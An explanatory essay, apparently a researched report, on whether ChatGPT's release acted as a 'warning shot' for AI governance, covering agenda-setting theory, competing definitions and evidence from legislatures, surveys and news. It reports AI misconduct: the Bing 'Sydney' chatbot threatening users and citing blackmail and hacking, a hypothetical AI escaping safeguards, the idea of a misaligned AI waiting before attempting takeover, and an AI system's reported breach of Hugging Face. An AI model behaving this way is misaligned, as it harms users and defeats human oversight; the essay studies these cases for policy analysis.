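# Warning shots in AI governance: what ChatGPT's release did to policy and what makes a demonstration alarm decision-makers

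## ChatGPT's release and how an issue reaches the top of a government's agenda

AI governance is the field concerned with how governments, companies and international bodies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. In this field, a warning shot is an event short of the feared disaster that decision-makers take as evidence of a larger danger to come. Writers disagree about the exact definition, but they often cite the release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Unlike other warning shots, such as reactor meltdowns and the hole in the ozone layer, it was a product launch with no accompanying disaster.

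### What OpenAI released

ChatGPT replies to typed questions and instructions in fluent prose and takes follow-up questions. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022), the San Francisco company that built ChatGPT, described it as a free "research preview" to gather feedback from users. OpenAI warned that the model sometimes wrote plausible but false answers, could change its reply when a user slightly rephrased a question, and sometimes complied with harmful requests. Fortune found in January 2023 that ChatGPT could produce business plans, poems and computer code in about a second, rarely as polished as an expert's work but often "half" decent. The magazine also found that it had almost no information about anything after 2021.

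Researchers had seen most of this before. The underlying model belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI then tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method it had already used for InstructGPT, an earlier model built to follow written instructions. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict how highly people would rate a reply. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher on the second model.

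Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called ChatGPT "not particularly innovative" in its underlying techniques, according to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. The technical record supports him, although he worked for a competitor and had a reason to play the product down. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind such models, in 2017, according to the technology news site The Decoder. When ChatGPT was released, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, had recently introduced Sparrow, a similar chatbot that could also search the internet.

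ChatGPT's release let anyone with a free account try a modern language model on their own homework, emails or code. It drew much more discussion than DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) suggest that this was because far more jobs depend on writing than on making pictures, and because readers find it harder to tell machine text from human text than to spot a machine-made image. They also credit Microsoft, which put the technology into products that people already used. That can explain why interest lasted but not the first rush, since Microsoft's search chatbot arrived more than two months after ChatGPT's launch.

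So people learned very different amounts from the same event. A specialist who had followed language models since 2020 had little reason to revise any forecast on 30 November, while a minister who had never used one had a lot of reason to.

### How fast it spread

OpenAI's staff underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes an inside account in which some employees bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced on Twitter that ChatGPT had passed one million users within five days.

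The most commonly cited figure, 100 million users in two months, is less well sourced. It comes from a note that analysts at UBS, a Swiss bank, published on 1 February 2023, which estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users in January (Cyprus Mail, 2023). The analysts used data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. The data showed an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives a figure from the same note of 123 million monthly unique visitors, up 116% in a month, which would put December at roughly 57 million.

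Visitor counts measure users imperfectly, because the same person on a phone and a laptop may count twice, and someone who visited once counts as much as someone who came back every day. The UBS analysts nonetheless compared their estimate with the nine months TikTok took to reach 100 million users and the two and a half years Instagram took. A news article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society objected that OpenAI had released no official figure that would make the comparison fair. *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps* (Brady, 2023) reports that OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users, a stricter measure, on 6 November 2023, when ChatGPT was eleven months old.

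Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) found that 58% of American adults had heard of the chatbot by March 2023. infoDOCKET's *A Majority of Americans Have Heard of ChatGPT* (2023), which reproduces more of the findings, reports that 14% had used it. With some 260 million adults in the United States, 14% is about 36 million people, which is compatible with a worldwide total near 100 million but does not confirm it. It is safe to say that ChatGPT reached many tens of millions of people within two months, a pace for which the UBS analysts found no match in twenty years of following the internet. For politics, the 58% may matter more than either user count, because voters and legislators can worry about a chatbot they have never used.

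### The six months after the launch

The launch did not stay alone in the news for long.

- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **January 2023.** Microsoft announces a further multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI.
- **7 February 2023.** Microsoft launches a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot.
- **14 March 2023.** OpenAI releases GPT-4, a considerably more capable model.
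- **22 March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, publishes an open letter. It asks AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asks governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories will not.
- **30 May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a single sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it, as do Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers.

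These events came so close together that it is hard to credit ChatGPT alone with what governments did afterwards. A minister who gave a first speech on AI in June 2023 could have been reacting to ChatGPT, to GPT-4, to either letter, or to a colleague who had read about them. Some of the later events would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and the pause letter concerned systems more powerful than GPT-4.

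However, ChatGPT plausibly helped cause several items on the list. Microsoft (2023) presented the new Bing as a reinvention of search, and Bass (2023) reported that the company wanted to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers. The two open letters reached an audience that had just spent weeks talking to a chatbot. If ChatGPT did help cause these later events, an analyst who excludes them to isolate its effect also excludes part of that effect.

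Timing is of limited help in isolating the effect of ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT had public attention largely to itself for the ten weeks before the new Bing launched, but those weeks included the winter holidays, and few governments decide anything important that quickly. Better evidence comes from official documents that name ChatGPT as a reason for acting, and from bills that existed before November 2022 and changed afterwards. Even with this evidence, the total of what governments did by late 2023 reflects a cluster of events that ChatGPT began, not just its release.

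### Streams, windows and focusing events

Political scientists had studied how subjects reach a government's agenda long before ChatGPT's release. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon defined an agenda as the list of subjects to which officials and the people around them give serious attention at a given time. Over several years, he interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to find out why some subjects made that list while equally serious ones did not.

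Kingdon argued that three streams run through government, each largely at its own pace. The first is problems, which officials notice through statistics, crises or complaints about existing programmes. The second is proposals, which civil servants, academics and lobbyists develop and revise, often years before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, meaning elections, the public mood and the balance among interest groups. The streams usually do not meet. Occasionally a crisis or a change of government opens a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then promote their proposal as a solution to the current problem. The window closes when attention moves on or when officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

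The protection of the ozone layer is an example of this mechanism. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, recounts how two chemists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted regulation for a decade, though the United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978. The problem became urgent in 1985, when scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The discovery mattered because so much else was ready by then. The UN Environment Programme had a negotiating framework in place, the chemical company DuPont had switched from opposing regulation to supporting it because it had substitutes to sell, and the Reagan administration, otherwise hostile to regulation, backed a strong treaty. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

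The Option Space also describes ChatGPT's release as opening a policy window, which advocates used to promote open letters, amendments to the European Union's AI Act and new AI safety institutes. This interpretation is sensible, but Kingdon's scheme is better at explaining changes after the fact than at predicting them, because almost any new law can be described as a meeting of the three streams. The scheme is more useful for asking which proposals already existed when ChatGPT appeared, and whether governments adopted those or wrote new ones.

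In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland strictly defined one part of Kingdon's account, the sudden event that draws attention to a problem. A focusing event in his sense is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm in future, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. The last condition matters because when a problem builds slowly, officials and established interests usually know of it first and can agree among themselves how to describe it. A sudden event removes that head start, and groups that want change get a hearing.

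The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania fits closely. On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault, made worse by operators' mistakes, led to a partial meltdown. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, yet about 140,000 people left the area, as The Option Space recounts. A film about a similar accident and its cover-up had opened twelve days earlier. People reacted to what the accident made them think might happen next time.

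ChatGPT only partly meets Birkland's definition. Its success was sudden and rare, and officials discovered it at the same time as the public, though over weeks rather than in a day. But it injured no particular town or group at launch, and people went on to argue about whether it revealed a greater future harm. Rauchfleisch and colleagues apply the term in a looser sense that covers impressive feats as well as accidents. They also describe the launch as a carefully staged spectacle, which is hard to reconcile with the account Willison quotes, in which the release was so low-key that many OpenAI employees did not notice it. OpenAI did choose to make the tool free and easy to use, but the scale of the event seems to have come from the users.

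### Attention, direction and lasting rules

An event can succeed completely at one stage of politics and fail at the next, so three outcomes should be measured separately. The first is attention, meaning how much time and notice decision-makers give to AI, which can be seen in speeches, hearings and parliamentary questions. Kingdon distinguished the subjects officials are paying attention to from the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on, and many subjects never move from the first list to the second.

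Attention to AI does not determine how a government responds. A government that has just noticed AI may restrain its developers, leave them alone and build defences such as better protection for computer networks, or conclude that the country is falling behind and spend money to catch up. The early public reaction to ChatGPT was also mixed. Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tweets from the first two months and found that people in technical occupations tended to join early and with enthusiasm, while those who wrote for a living came later and were more sceptical. The conversation grew more critical mainly because new people joined it, not because the early enthusiasts changed their minds. Politicians would therefore have heard different views in December than in February.

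The last outcome is lasting, binding rules, meaning legal obligations that someone enforces and that remain in effect after attention has moved elsewhere. Declarations, voluntary commitments and advisory bodies may help bring about such rules, but a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

Three Mile Island scores differently on each count. The accident drew enormous attention at home and abroad. The United States moved toward restraint. The nuclear regulator tightened its requirements on training and emergency planning, and utilities cancelled many planned reactors, although orders had begun to decline before the accident. Internationally, The Option Space finds that governments studied the American reports and revised their own procedures, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency began safety reviews for countries that asked for them. Despite the heavy press coverage, no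 treaty followed.

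## What counts as a warning shot

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" in two nearly opposite ways. Some reserve the term for a catastrophe. Others hold that an event stops being a warning shot once it does serious harm, because a warning should come before the damage. So someone who says governments will act "after a warning shot" could mean after a million deaths or after an embarrassing software fault.

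### A catastrophe, or any cause for concern

The narrowest definition comes from *Warning shot*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It describes a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by increasing concern about future catastrophes. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of alarming events in the history of other technologies by the research group AI Impacts, repeats this definition and adds that large-scale harm has to occur.

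Hardly any of the twelve cases in AI Impacts' catalogue would qualify under this definition. The catalogue includes Three Mile Island and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, but AI Impacts grades the harm as global only for the COVID-19 pandemic, which it lists because the virus may have escaped from a laboratory. AI Impacts found that the pandemic led to some efforts to ban risky virus research but no significant change in policy, so even this case may not have reduced any risk. Without a clear historical example, the definition is of little use for studying how governments react.

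The broad definition covers any event that makes an extreme future risk vivid to policymakers and the public. The event may be an accident, a scientific finding such as the hole in the ozone layer, or a display of what a system can do. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, notes both uses. In its example, an AI system tries to break out of its safeguards and its operators catch it before it does any harm, which is a warning shot in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. AISafety.info traces the term's first use in AI safety to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. It also counts Three Mile Island as a notable warning shot, although AI Impacts rates the harm there as too small to measure.

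Other writers restrict the type of event instead of the amount of harm. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, defines the term as a non-existential public display of misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This definition leaves out misuse, so if a terrorist used an obedient model to design a pathogen, the attack would not count, however many people died.

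A warning shot can also be defined by its effect alone, whatever the event. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) asked for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people (governments, AI researchers and similar groups) who were then sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. A commenter objected that this was a very high bar, that COVID-19 would probably not meet it for pandemics, and that on such a definition there might never again be a warning shot for any existential risk.

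People's predictions also depend on how frightening they think an event must be to count as a warning shot. Kokotajlo thought warning shots unlikely, because an AI system would have to be clever enough to do frightening damage but not clever enough to succeed if it tried to take over. A system in that narrow range would probably realise that it couldn't yet succeed, and wait. The commenter expected plenty of lesser scares, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. The two disagreed partly about how AI systems would behave, but much of their disagreement came from how frightening an event each had in mind.

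*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay that argues for halting progress towards superhuman AI, treats warning shots as events that could persuade people who are waiting for more evidence, often but not always by doing harm. Whether a warning shot is "successful", meaning that it leads to effective action, is a separate question in the essay. Its candidates include a stock market crash linked to AI, whistleblowing by laboratory employees, and demonstrations that frighten people without hurting anyone.

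### Fire alarms, warning signs, trigger events and Sputnik moments

Writers often use "warning shot" interchangeably with several overlapping terms, but each term describes a different thing to look for.

"Fire alarm" is the best-known term. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) bases the idea on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Each person stayed calm to avoid looking panicky and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

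Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, would have no such alarm, because every sign of its approach would be open to argument. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Some people had expected Go to be among the last things computers would master, but after AlphaGo won, anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

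In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) disputed the comparison, arguing that real fire alarms do not work by creating common knowledge and that people frequently ignore them. In one experiment, participants kept filling out questionnaires while the alarm sounded. Grace accepted that people tend to be less cautious about a risk when others are watching. Her objection weakens Yudkowsky's account of real alarms more than it weakens the concept, since an event that made action socially acceptable would still matter a great deal.

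A fire drill has that effect without being a warning shot, because everyone leaves the building but nobody comes to expect a greater danger. Conversely, suppose an intelligence agency stops an attempt to make a biological weapon with AI and tells only a few ministers. If this convinces them that worse is coming, it is a warning shot but not a fire alarm, because nobody else knows. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* also distinguishes the two by saying that fire alarms concern how capable AI has become and typically do not involve damage or misbehaviour.

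A "warning sign" is wider than either. On the EA Forum, the term covers anything that increases concern about a particular existential risk, including public outreach campaigns and an exceptionally persuasive book. A book can change a minister's mind, but it isn't a warning shot, because it is an argument about the danger rather than an instance of it. Three Mile Island was a warning shot but not a warning sign of existential risk. American regulators took it as evidence that a much worse reactor accident could happen, but no one expected a reactor accident to end humanity.

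The term "trigger event" comes from the theory of protest. AI Impacts quotes a definition of it as a highly publicised, shocking incident that vividly reveals a critical social problem to the public. The Tuskegee syphilis study fits this definition exactly. In 1972 Americans learned that researchers had for decades left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated, to study the damage after death. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later, which led to ethics boards for federally funded research on human subjects. But the study was not a warning shot, because it was itself the outrage rather than a small early sign of a larger one. The biological weapons case is a warning shot without being a trigger event, since a plot that only ministers know about cannot shock the public.

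A "Sputnik moment" involves rivalry. AI Impacts records the term as meaning an event that convinces people they must do something, especially when a country sees that a competitor has a technology it lacks. The term comes from the Soviet satellite launch of 1957. *Warning shots*, another forum essay, gives that launch as an example of a warning shot, and an event can be both when officials fear what a rival will do with its lead. If a foreign company releases a better product and a government worries only about lost sales, that is a Sputnik moment but not a warning shot. Three Mile Island was a warning shot but not a Sputnik moment, since no rival country was ahead.

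### The Bing chatbot and Gwern's objection

Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave the argument a concrete example soon after its launch in February 2023. In long conversations it would take on an "alter ego" named Sydney. *Bing's threats are a warning shot* collects replies in which it threatened users, professed love for them and begged them to free it. Zvi recounts in *AI #1*, a newsletter round-up, that after one user published the chatbot's hidden rules on Twitter, it found out and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." In another reply, it listed blackmail and hacking among the things it could do to a user.

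People who read these transcripts drew different lessons. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* presented the hostile replies as a failure to make the system behave as intended. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a post of 17 February 2023, focused more on capability. It judged the chatbot much smarter than ChatGPT, guessed that it ran on the unreleased GPT-4, and pointed to the enormous sums at stake if Microsoft attacked Google's search business. Zvi reported that people who had never been frightened by AI now were. Many others found the episode hilarious, set Sydney's lines to music and shared memes about her.

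In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the essayist Gwern (2024) took the laughter as evidence that there will be no AI warning shots, because a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The argument starts from the ordinary meaning of the term. When soldiers fire warning shots at a car approaching a checkpoint and then kill the people inside, people call it a shooting, not a warning shot. A true warning shot therefore does no serious harm, and an observer who sees no harm can always dismiss the event as a minor bug. On this view, promising to take the risk seriously once there is a warning shot is circular, because an event counts as a warning shot only if it convinces people of the risk.

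Gwern adds that early failures will look feeble because a weak system's attempts at manipulation are transparent and its threats are funny when it cannot carry them out. Adults laugh when a small child threatens to kill them because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has similar grounds for confidence about how AI systems will develop.

Near misses also support two opposite inferences. Commanders came close to launching nuclear weapons several times during the Cold War. One person might conclude that nuclear war was a real possibility, and another that the danger was overblown, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Gwern connects the second reaction to "normalisation of deviance", in which people who break a safety rule without consequences come to treat the breach as safe. This is why investigators of industrial accidents keep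 finding earlier warnings that people on the spot saw but carried on after, because nothing terrible had followed.

The later history of Sydney fits this pattern. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who ran Bing, treated the outbursts as a bug to patch. By 2024, Gwern notes, people were reporting similar personas in other companies' models, most strikingly in an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. That model had probably learned about Sydney from the many pages written about it. The investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY" that August. The patches to Bing had not removed the underlying problem, but by then the story was no longer new.

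One reply is that many people use "warning shot" to mean something like a successful terrorist attack, with damage that nobody can deny and politicians who feel forced to act. The warning is then about extinction, and the event that delivers it can be any disaster short of that. This answers the claim that a warning shot must by definition be harmless, but people may still dispute what the disaster means. After an attack by a hacker group with a rogue AI, a government could decide that its problem was hackers rather than AI. COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, by the estimate in *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, yet the essay finds that societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

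A better definition separates the event from its reception. A candidate warning shot is an event that could be read as evidence of a larger danger, and it becomes a warning shot only if decision-makers read it that way. This removes the circularity that Gwern complains of, at least for a historian. A researcher can list candidates by what happened, then check speeches, letters and official papers to see how decision-makers interpreted each one. Some candidates will fail this test, so the definition is not empty. Bing's threats were plainly a candidate, but whether they were a warning shot depends on how decision-makers interpreted them, not on whether bloggers were alarmed or users were amused.

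The separation does not help anyone predict which candidates will succeed. It also does not help people who want to wait for a warning shot before acting, because they still have not said what would count as one. They can fix this only by naming an observation in advance and committing to a response. Yudkowsky complained that nobody had convincingly described a future sign for artificial general intelligence, the time it would leave and the projects that should then begin. Even such a commitment can fail if the event arrives in small steps and people get used to each one.

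The separation also doesn't settle how many decision-makers have to be convinced. One worried junior minister surely wouldn't matter much, and Kokotajlo's threshold, a majority of sceptics, may be higher than any event reaches. It seems better to report who was alarmed and how senior they were than to pick a percentage.

### ChatGPT and the problem of the wrong danger

Under the narrow definition, ChatGPT is not a warning shot, because its release caused no catastrophe. It also fails the test in *Preparing for a warning shot*, because people were struck by how well the chatbot did what they asked. It fits most easily under the broad definition, as a capability demonstration that made later, more powerful systems easier to imagine.

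A minister who tried ChatGPT and decided to subsidise a national competitor had noticed AI without necessarily being frightened by it. Among those who were frightened, a teacher might worry about cheating, a copywriter about losing work, a security official about propaganda, and a researcher about a step towards systems that nobody could control. ChatGPT raised all of these concerns at once without showing which of them justified legislation.

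Whether ChatGPT was a warning shot depends on the decision-maker. It was one for those who came to expect something worse because of it, and some probably did. Within a year, the British and American governments had announced institutes to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, which is hard to explain if nobody in office expected such abilities to appear. It is safer to call the launch and the events it set off a warning shot than to say this of the launch alone.

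An event can also alarm decision-makers about something it has little to do with. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep as events that fed opposition to genetically modified organisms, though it grades the relevance of both to that subject as low. Mad cow disease reached people in Britain in the mid-1990s after farmers had fed cattle meat-and-bone meal, and had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Dolly, whose birth scientists announced in 1997, was a clone and harmed nobody. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose by double digits in many European countries, supermarkets removed the products, and national bans led to a de facto moratorium in the EU. The catalogue lists the same outcome for both events, so it cannot show how much either contributed. AI Impacts also warns that it is less sure of the cases it did not study in depth.

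If mad cow disease moved ministers to ban modified crops, it was a warning shot about modified crops, even though it was poor evidence about them. If the definition required sound reasoning, every question about whether a past event counts would become a dispute about who was right. Yudkowsky expected any general panic about AI to rest on terrible reasoning and focus on relatively trivial dangers. Such a panic could still include a warning shot about those trivial dangers.

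The reverse mistake is to overlook AI's role in an event. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* imagines armed robots policing a crowd in a wealthy democracy and points out that the public might be angry at the police and the robots' manufacturers but not at AI developers. If a foreign enemy used AI to attack the power grid, people would probably blame the enemy. Either event could alarm a whole government and still not be a warning shot about AI. A description of an event as a warning shot is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which danger people took the event to warn of.

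### The working definition

These cases do not change the definition given at the start. A warning shot is an event short of the feared disaster that decision-makers take as evidence of a larger danger. The event may do great harm or none, as long as the people it alarms fear something worse. Decision-makers are elected politicians, ministers, senior officials and regulators who can start, block or change policy.

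Decision-makers' reaction has to show in what they say or do. In September 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson described its own system's breach of the AI company Hugging Face as a warning about more capable AI, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company's description is not enough to settle whether the breach was a warning shot. Senator Josh Hawley's letter to OpenAI is better evidence, because he is a decision-maker and he treated the breach as part of a wider problem by also asking about "other incidents of AI models going rogue".

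This definition excludes the feared disaster itself and slow trends that never produce an identifiable event. It also excludes books, campaigns and open letters, which argue that a danger exists but are not instances of it. An event could still qualify if it frightens only researchers or the public, or if it only impresses officials or makes them worry only about a competitor's sales.

A warning shot does not have to reduce risk either. The EA Forum counts a catastrophe as a warning shot only if it reduces existential risk, which makes every warning shot beneficial. Under that definition, nobody could find out whether alarming a government leads to restraint, an arms race or nothing.

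## How far ChatGPT raised governments' attention to AI

Governments gave AI far more attention in 2023 than in 2022. Legislators held more hearings, introduced more bills and made more speeches about it, and the number of witnesses at US congressional hearings rose far above its earlier trend. ChatGPT's share of this increase is harder to determine because most of the counts are yearly. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month before the end of 2022, and GPT-4, the Bing chatbot and the two open letters all followed in 2023.

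### Hearings, bills and speeches

Committee time is scarce, so the number of witnesses legislators call on a subject is a reasonable measure of their attention to it. The longest-running count for AI is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. U.S. congressional hearings on AI had 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023.

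Bills are a looser measure, because a legislator can introduce one with little effort. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, report that members of Congress proposed 88 bills on AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 171 for 2023 and 221 for 2024, when only four AI bills passed. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, which Hatz and colleagues report as a 440% increase. That implies about 35 bills the year before.

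The political calendar exaggerates these jumps. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and members introduce many bills at the start of the next one, which began in January 2023. Some state legislatures, including that of Texas, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. But the calendar cannot explain most of the rise in Congress, because members introduced more AI bills in 2024, the second year of that Congress, than in 2023.

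There is less evidence from outside the United States. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the 2016 level. Ninefold growth since 2016 averages about 32% a year, so the 21% rise in 2024 was below average. Mentions had been growing for years, but these figures don't show how much of the growth came before ChatGPT.

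In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) analyzed transcripts of speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly, using both software that detects patterns in language and their own close reading. Discussion of AI rose in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's release. In their abstract, they describe the rise as a "steep surge" without giving its size, and attribute it mainly to concerns about ethics and regulation.

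Legislatures differed in what they emphasised about AI. American legislators stressed defence, Singapore's linked AI to economic innovation and workforce skills, and the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss politicians talked about AI less than the others, and mostly about how to regulate it. The American emphasis fits the hearing records, in which national security and defence drew 74 witnesses between 2017 and 2025, second only to general AI governance with 113. Each legislature seems to have approached AI through its existing concerns, which would help explain why ChatGPT led to different policies in different places.

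Members of the European Parliament talked more about AI after ChatGPT's release, but what they said changed less. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German internet research institute CAIS (not the Center for AI Safety), summarises a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer of parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. They found that the Parliament's narratives about AI stayed largely the same after ChatGPT appeared. Throughout the period, members presented AI as governable through coordinated regulation, and their narratives prominently featured heroes and beneficiaries. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the Parliament already had a settled way of talking about AI when many more people began paying attention.

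### What local officials in the United States thought

Counts of bills and speeches measure how often politicians bring up AI, but not what they privately expect from it. Hatz and colleagues came closer by surveying elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships before and after ChatGPT's release. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys local government, drew random samples of officials in places with more than 1,000 residents. In the first wave 524 officials completed the questionnaire, and in the second 504 did.

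The first wave ended at least five months before ChatGPT's release. The paper dates it to April and May 2022 in its summary, but to May and June 2022 in its description of the method. The second wave ran in May and June 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and the letter that called for a pause.

| Share of local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| agreed that the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
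| agreed, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| agreed, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by eighteen points, which is too much to be an accident of sampling. With two samples of this size, chance could plausibly produce a gap of about six points. A change in the mix of parties doesn't explain the rise either, because the second sample had a slightly higher share of Republicans, who are less keen on regulation.

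The two waves questioned separate samples, so the survey cannot show that any individual official changed their mind. A different sort of official may also have chosen to answer in 2023. The larger shift among Republicans is less certain than the overall rise, because the difference between the parties' shifts was not statistically significant, and Democrats started higher and had less room to rise.

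The finding that officials grew more pessimistic about AI's overall impact is less certain, because Hatz and colleagues also used the question about overall impact to measure the outcome of an experiment inside the survey. Some answers may therefore reflect the experiment as well as the officials' settled views. On more specific questions, such as AI's effects on jobs, surveillance and democracy, they found no statistically significant change between the survey waves and concluded that expectations had stayed stable.

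"Stable" may be slightly too strong. Democrats, the baseline group in the statistical model, were estimated to have become more pessimistic on six of the seventeen questions about specific impacts, including jobs, incomes and misinformation, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. These changes were no longer significant after Hatz and colleagues corrected for testing many questions at once. The correction is good practice because some results will look significant by luck, but it also makes real changes easier to miss.

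Across both waves, 57% of these officials thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to make them. Officials may find it easier to support government regulation when someone else will have to write the rules. The survey is good evidence that opinion changed in 2023, but much weaker evidence that AI had reached the agendas of town and county councils.

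Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the global rise in regulation, but say they cannot rule out other influences during the same period. Between the two waves, the public also got its first access to GPT-4, Bing's chatbot, Google's Bard and the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The officials were all local and American, so ministers, members of Congress and foreign politicians may have reacted differently.

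### An urgent brief in Canberra

In February 2023, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources sent its minister, Ed Husic, a brief about ChatGPT. The department marked it "Urgent" and called for a "rapid response". This account comes from emails that journalists obtained under freedom of information law, described in Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* (2023).

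The brief is better evidence that ChatGPT caused the rise in attention than any of the yearly counts, because it named ChatGPT and its November launch, and civil servants sent it before OpenAI released GPT-4 and before either open letter appeared. The Australian government might have turned to generative AI later in 2023 anyway, but in February it gave ChatGPT as the reason.

In the brief, the department cited growing public awareness of generative AI and media coverage of job security and cheating in academic courses. In the lines that Capital Brief quotes, the department did not say that it had tested the chatbot or that it expected a more dangerous system to follow. Civil servants had noticed that the public and the press were talking about ChatGPT and thought their minister would need something to say, but this attention fell short of a warning shot.

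Although ChatGPT got the government's attention quickly, Capital Brief reported that eight months after the release the government was still working out how to regulate the technology. One brief from one department cannot show how other governments reacted, and officials call many things urgent. But the brief does document how public and press interest led the department to write to the minister, a route into government that the larger studies can only infer.

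### From the public to the government

News coverage of AI rose enough after ChatGPT's release to make a minister ask questions. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over six times as many, although the abstract claims a tenfold rise. Even the sixfold figure may be somewhat high, because they found the articles through Google, which seems to favour recent pages.

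AI coverage that did not mention ChatGPT also grew after the launch. At most of the outlets, between half and three-quarters of AI articles after the launch mentioned ChatGPT, and at the others the share was lower. At least a quarter therefore did not mention it. That is more than 200 articles a month, which exceeds the monthly total for all AI articles before the launch. Either ChatGPT made editors more interested in AI generally or something else was raising interest at the same time. Ryazanov and colleagues favour the first explanation but do not claim to have established a cause.

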